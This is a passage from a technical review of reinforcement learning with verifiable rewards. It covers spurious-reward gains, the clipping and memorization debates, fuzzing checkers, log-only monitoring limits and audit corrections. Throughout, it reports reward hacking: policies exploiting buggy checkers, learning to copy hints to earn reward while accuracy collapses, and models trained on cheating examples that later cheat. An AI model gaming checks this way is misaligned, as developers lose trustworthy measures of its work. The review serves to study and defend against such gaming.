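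Relying on the policy's most common answer is also risky over a long training run. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded agreement among the rollouts and used no references, Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer 0 to science questions regardless of their content. Online Label Refinement is safer because it keeps many of the original references and its second condition blocks sudden changes in the answer.

### Coin flips that raised the score

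Shao and colleagues replaced the checker with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The table shows how much each one raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 after 300 training steps. The model started at 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, only on problems where it was marked wrong | +24.1 |
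| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

A coin flip has J = 0, so the theory of random errors predicts no improvement except by chance. Most other models did not show the same gains. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models usually scored about the same or worse after training with uninformative rewards. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. Rewards other than the one for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

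#### Clipping

In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues left open what caused the gains. In a February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, commonly 20%, in the direction of the push.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a numerical example in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Clipping lets a token with a probability of 0.5 move between 0.4 and 0.6, so random pushes in the two directions roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability. Clipping can therefore block downward pushes on this token but never upward ones. Over many coin-flip rewards, tokens that are already likely become more likely on average.

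In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this could strengthen the model's useful habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning. The model can't run the code, but its answers on MATH-500 were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%.

But this habit can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer stayed the same, using code every time would raise the score from 49.4% to 60.9%, or 11.5 points, about half of the 21.4-point gain.

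*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes the clipping explanation more directly. They derive a limit on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that the effect is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy's outputs less varied, but this alone doesn't make them more accurate.

#### Memorized test questions

Wu and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. Given only the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's completion rate was zero. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers.

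Wu and colleagues tested this by training the model on generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse.

This shows that random rewards don't help on every task, but it doesn't prove that memorization caused the gain on MATH-500. The new problems were long calculations with decimals, which require a different skill from competition mathematics, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. The memorization and clipping explanations can also both be true. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping strengthens memorized answers because the model is already likely to produce them.

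#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and argue that memorized tests can't fully explain them. They propose an explanation based on how random rewards misplace credit, in which the benefit depends on the strength of the starting model. They also tested mainly on MATH-500, so their evidence has a similar weakness to the result it is meant to explain. The Llama results are more useful than the QwQ results, because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

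*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides evidence against attributing the gains from random rewards only to Qwen or to memorized training problems. The researchers trained an intermediate version of OLMo 2 with coin-flip rewards on strings of random tokens. When each string followed an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Because the strings contained no problems to memorize, the random updates must have strengthened a more general behaviour that the instruction triggered.

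Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. At least part of the gain may reflect an unusually low starting score. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that removing the chat template, the standard formatting around a conversation, also raised the score substantially. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list the paper first among studies whose reported scores differ from official or standardized ones.

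### What this means for comparing checkers

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a perfect reward raises its MATH-500 score only 7.7 points more than training it with rewards assigned by coin flip. Similar scores from two checkers in this setup are therefore weak evidence that their errors don't matter. In Xu and colleagues' TinyV experiment, for example, reducing false negatives hardly changed this model's score on MATH-500 but clearly raised its score on HardVerify-Math. A large gain over the untrained model is also weak evidence that a checker works well, because a checker that ignores the answers could produce most of that gain.

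A clear difference between two checkers is still informative if the model, prompt and training problems are the same. It is more convincing on a benchmark that the model hasn't memorized. Huang and colleagues compared rule-based and hybrid checkers using Qwen2.5-7B. Wu and colleagues reported that this model, given the first 60% of a problem's text, could complete 21.2% of MATH-500 problems but only 0.4% of Minerva Math problems. Minerva Math was one of the two benchmarks on which the hybrid helped most, so memorization is unlikely to explain the gain there.

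Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families. The OLMo result suggests that this is not enough, because a model from another family may also improve without information about correctness. An additional training run with coin-flip rewards directly measures how much a model improves without that information. In Rad and colleagues' code experiment, the model barely improved in such a run, so almost all of its improvement with accurate rewards depended on the checker.

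## Finding checker errors before and during training

Tests before training can reveal faults in a checker, but they can't prove that it has none. During training, the rewards alone don't show which rewarded answers are wrong, so developers have to recheck some of those answers with a more reliable method to find out.

### Attacking a checker with generated answers

Xin tested rule checkers with rewritten reference answers that were certain to be correct. Fuzzing, a common software testing method, covers a wider range of inputs by using a program to generate many awkward ones and see whether the software being tested mishandles any. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed checkers for arithmetic answers, short Python programs and tool calls. A tool call is a structured command that a model writes for other software to carry out, such as a request to schedule an event.

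Ray wrote two checkers for each task, one with deliberate bugs and one that was stricter. The buggy arithmetic checker took the first number in the response as the answer. The buggy program checker ran only the visible tests and also accepted a program that simply printed the expected output. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Task | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the buggy checker | Accepted by the strict checker |
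|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Programs | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray's results are more useful for comparing repairs than for estimating how often real checkers err, because Ray inserted the bugs and designed the answers to trigger them. Requiring a marked final answer cut the arithmetic checker's false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory final answers then changed nothing, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the remaining errors. For programs, ignoring printed output lowered the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests lowered it to zero.

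Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic answers. All 10 mentioned the correct value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer, so a developer who doesn't require a marked answer might not count these as errors. A checker based on SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers in the test, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A false-positive rate of zero therefore means little unless the developer also knows how many answers the checker could parse.

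Ray simulated training with a very simple policy that learned to choose among ready-made answers. With the buggy arithmetic checker, the policy's average reward reached 0.97, although only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict checker, its average reward was 0.91 and 91% of its answers were correct. Ray did not train a language model, so the simulation doesn't show how quickly a language model would find these bugs.

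The 120 wrong arithmetic answers came from a list of mistakes that Ray had thought of, and the strict checker guarded against the same mistakes. A policy may make others, so accepting none of the 120 does not establish a low false-positive rate on a policy's answers. If the 120 had been a random sample of a policy's mistakes, accepting none would have put the rate below about 2.5% with 95% confidence. An accepted wrong answer proves that the checker has a fault, wherever the answer came from.

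Tests with crafted answers have exposed faults in published benchmarks too. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a test in which the checkers of MathConstruct, a mathematics benchmark, accepted all 127 invalid constructions that applied to its problems. Some faults can be found just by reading the code. One user noticed that a record-deletion check in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, would also accept deleting unrelated records.

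### Predicting what training will do

Finding a fault in a checker doesn't show how much harm it will do, but answers sampled from the policy before training can help estimate this. In Zhang's audit of the MBPP tests, such samples predicted where false positives would appear during training. This works best when the policy keeps making the same kinds of mistake.

GRPO compares the answers in a group, so a checker's ranking of them matters. In their experiment on access-control explanations, Arunkumar and colleagues define a checker's *selection error* as the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. A perfect checker scores 0, and one that picks at random scores 0.5.

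A checker that scored only the decision, not the reasons for it, had a selection error of 0.504. In training, nearly every answer soon earned the full reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. Another checker tested only whether the stated reasons were sufficient to justify the decision. Its selection error was 0.208, because it couldn't detect irrelevant extra reasons. The policy learned to add them, and by the end of training its explanations averaged 0.940 on this checker, while their true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

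In one case, selection error predicted the result of training better than the researchers' intuition did. A model judge had a selection error of only 0.090, and the policy trained with it reached a true reward of 0.865, about the same as with exact checking (0.871). The researchers had expected the policy to exploit this judge because the judge overrated the explanations that the policy wrote before training.

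This method has the same weakness as fuzzing, since somebody has to write the test answers before knowing what the policy will produce. It also requires a trustworthy way to rank those answers, which many tasks lack.

### Why the training log can be misleading

The training reward counts every accepted answer, right or wrong, so it can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a checker never rejects a correct answer. If it accepts 60% of the policy's answers and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, 54% of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 80% of answers and 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, the reward has risen by 20 points, but only 48% of all answers are correct.

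Testing the checker again on a stored set of answers won't reveal this change. An unchanged rule checker gives the same verdicts on the same answers, so its measured error rate stays constant. Detecting the change requires testing the checker on the policy's new answers.

Moya and colleagues work out exactly when reward and correctness move in opposite directions. They assume a fixed checker with no false negatives and training in very small steps that follow the exact gradient of the reward. Let $p$ be the share of all answers that the checker accepts, which equals the average reward, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then $p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

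$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain in correct answers from higher acceptance, and the second is the loss from a growing share of wrong ones. Correctness falls when

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt}$$

For example, suppose $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.1, and one step raises $p$ by 0.01 and $q$ by 0.02. The gain is 0.009 and the loss is 0.012, so the reward rises by one percentage point while correctness falls by about 0.3 percentage points. Moya and colleagues prove that the reward never falls under their assumptions, so whenever the loss exceeds the gain, the reward rises while correctness falls.

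Whether $q$ grows depends on the sum of the two effects described earlier. Let $v_C$, $v_W$ and $v_R$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. Then $q$ grows when

$$(v_W - v_C)\cdot(v_C - v_R) + q\,\lVert v_W - v_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is the side effect of learning correct answers. It is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes the model favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. The second term is the effect that strengthens as $q$ grows.

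In one of the paper's simulations, the first term starts at −1 and the second at $4q$, so the share of wrong answers grows at first only if it starts above 25%. The results fit this threshold. With an initial share of 10%, reward and correctness rose together. With 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell from the start. The threshold isn't universal, since changing only the rejected answers prevented the decline in the 30% case.

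### The same log with different answer keys

Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, identify the wrong answers from a training log, even one that contains every prompt, answer, reward, gradient and network parameter.

Two training runs with the same starting policy, checker and random choices produce identical logs, even if every accepted answer is correct under the first run's answer key and some are wrong under the second's. Because the policy is the same, both runs begin with the same answers. The checker gives those answers the same rewards, which lead to the same update, so the policy also writes the same answers in the next step and every step after it.

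A monitor that reads only the log must therefore give the same result for both runs. If it raises a correct alarm under the second key, it also raises a false one under the first. Random choices don't help, because the monitor's chance of a correct alarm still equals its chance of a false one.

Knowing that some answers are wrong doesn't show which ones. For this part of the proof, Moya and colleagues take two keys that disagree about whether each accepted answer is correct. The logs are again identical under both keys, so any guess about a particular answer is right under only one of them.

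The same pair of keys shows that no correction based only on the log can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. An update that makes wrong answers less likely under one key makes correct answers less likely under the other. The KL penalty has the same problem because it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. If the KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.02, the share of accepted wrong answers can change by at most 10 percentage points, but it can still go up.

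These results rule out a guarantee, but a monitor could still be useful. The proof allows any answer key that fits the verdicts, including absurd ones. Someone who understands the task can reject most of these keys by reading the answers. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, for example, the average response had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, short enough to raise suspicion. But the reader has to know what a solution should look like, which the rewards don't show. That knowledge also won't help with a program that looks sensible but fails on a rare input.

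### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues use "audit" to mean a trusted judgement of whether an accepted answer is correct. Their correction uses audits to estimate $h$, the direction of change in the network's parameters that would make accepted wrong answers more likely, and then pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

Pushing directly against $h$ could also make correct answers less likely, because the same parameters produce both. The researchers therefore remove the part of $h$ that lies along the reward gradient $g$. The remaining part, $h_\perp$, has no immediate effect on the share of answers that the checker accepts. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so whatever the correction takes from the wrong ones goes to the correct ones. The full update is

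$$g - \lambda h_\perp$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Wrong answers become less common and correct ones more common if

$$\lambda\,\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2 > h \cdot g$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training increases accepted wrong answers, and the correction has to outweigh it.

The guarantee also assumes that the audits cover every accepted wrong answer the policy can produce. Partial coverage works if the errors the audits find pull the network in roughly the same direction as the ones they miss. Auditors can get a representative sample by choosing accepted answers at random and weighting the results. If they check a quarter of the accepted answers, each error they find counts four times. The estimate is then right on average, but it can be far off for a single batch.

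The researchers tried this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits by a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The checker checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and an incorrect beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Each run then used 320 answers over 20 steps. The table shows averages over five runs on new problems.

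| Training | Accepted answers audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With the correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With the correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Simpler correction (all of $h$) | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Simpler correction (all of $h$) | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Without audits, the reward became almost perfect while the model nearly stopped solving the task. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers prevented this and took an average of only 72 audits per run. Egashira and colleagues had to use a trusted checker at every second step to prevent a collapse, though their task and models were different.

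The simpler correction, which leaves $h$ unchanged, ended slightly ahead in both cases. The more elaborate version mainly improved faster. After five steps with full auditing, it answered 85.0% of a separate set of problems correctly, compared with 65.6% for the simpler version. The audits themselves therefore seem to account for the final result.

The task made errors easy to find. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and copying the hint was an obvious shortcut. If only 3% had been wrong, 72 audits would have found about two errors, which is little evidence for a correction. Moya and colleagues also assume that the audits are always right. If the checker also rejects some correct answers, reducing the number of wrong answers it accepts doesn't guarantee that the policy solves more problems.

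### Auditing a sample of rewarded answers

A developer can also use audits just to measure $q$, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong. If an auditor checks a random sample of 200 rewarded answers and finds 6 wrong ones, the estimate of $q$ is 3%. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 1.4% to 6.4%.

The 3% is not the false-positive rate, because it is a share of the *accepted* answers and the false-positive rate is a share of the *wrong* ones. Two batches of 1,000 answers show the difference, assuming that all the rejected answers are wrong:

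| | Earlier batch | Later batch |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong among the accepted (3%) | 15 | 27 |
| Rejected answers | 500 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 15/515 = 2.9% | 27/127 = 21% |

The audit gives the same result for both batches, but the checker's false-positive rate is seven times as high in the second. To estimate both error rates, the auditor also needs a sample of rejected answers. If 5% of the 500 rejected answers in the earlier batch were correct, there would be 25 false negatives and 510 correct answers in total. The false-negative rate would be 25/510 (4.9%), the false-positive rate would be 15/490 (3.1%), and J would be about 0.92.

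If the 200 answers come from 25 complete groups of eight, they may repeat the same few mistakes. With the within-group correlation that Xin estimated, they would be about as informative as 43 independent answers. Taking one rewarded answer from each of 200 groups avoids this, but groups with many accepted answers then need more weight. Auditors also make mistakes, and one who wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers would produce about two of the six errors in the example.

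The result applies only to the policy that wrote the answers. Training can make a rare error common, so the developer has to repeat the audit as the policy changes. With samples of 200, a rise from 6 wrong answers to 12 could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, from 3% to 6%, the developer would need about 750 answers in each audit.

A low error rate isn't necessarily safe. Only about 1.2% of the worked examples in *Countdown-Code* contained cheating, yet two of the models trained on them later cheated in most of their attempts. A random sample of 200 examples would have contained two or three cheats on average, and none about 9% of the time. Auditors should therefore read the errors as well as count them, and give more attention to one wrong answer that the checker would accept on every problem than to several unrelated slips.

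### What a survey of 58 studies found

Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion in their October 2026 survey of 58 studies. They argue that the pattern an error follows affects training more than its frequency does. In most of the studies, random errors only slowed learning, while errors that the policy could learn to trigger sometimes led to a plateau or collapse, even if they were rare at first. Systematic errors outside the policy's control tended to reduce accuracy gradually or do little harm.

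The clearest support comes from comparisons within single experiments. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while one that accepted every answer containing "python" lowered it by 85. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, the number of problems that shared an accepted wrong answer explained 43% of the variation in how far training shifted the balance between wrong and correct answers, while the false-positive rate explained 12%. The network was tiny, but the experiment varied the two factors separately.

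Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that the error rate still matters among errors of the same kind. Their claim is also easier to apply after training than before, because a developer often can't tell whether an error is exploitable until they run the training. Arunkumar and colleagues' selection error is one attempt to measure something useful before training.

The survey also proposes a reporting protocol, because many papers don't describe their checkers well enough for others to compare the results. Its main items are:

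| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Name, version and extraction settings, and the separate grader used for the final evaluation |
| Errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, plus attacks on any model judge |
| Training | A trusted reward next to the training reward, both the final and the best checkpoint, and the variation between runs |
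| Evaluation | More than one model family, runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, and benchmarks newer than the model |
| Data | Audited reference answers, and the checker's verdicts and code |

Most published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, so measuring errors on the policy's own answers would fill the largest gap in the published evidence. Two measurements can show that a checker became less accurate but not when it happened, so a developer who wants to stop a failing run needs more frequent audits.

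Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Few of the trained policies have more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several important results each come from a single run. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

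Some of the 44 studies also trained models other than Qwen, and the differences suggest that Qwen results may not carry over. Compared with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen models tolerated reversed rewards better in Lv and colleagues' experiments and learned to cheat more readily in *Countdown-Code*. The literature may therefore understate the harm from random errors and overstate how readily other models exploit a checker.
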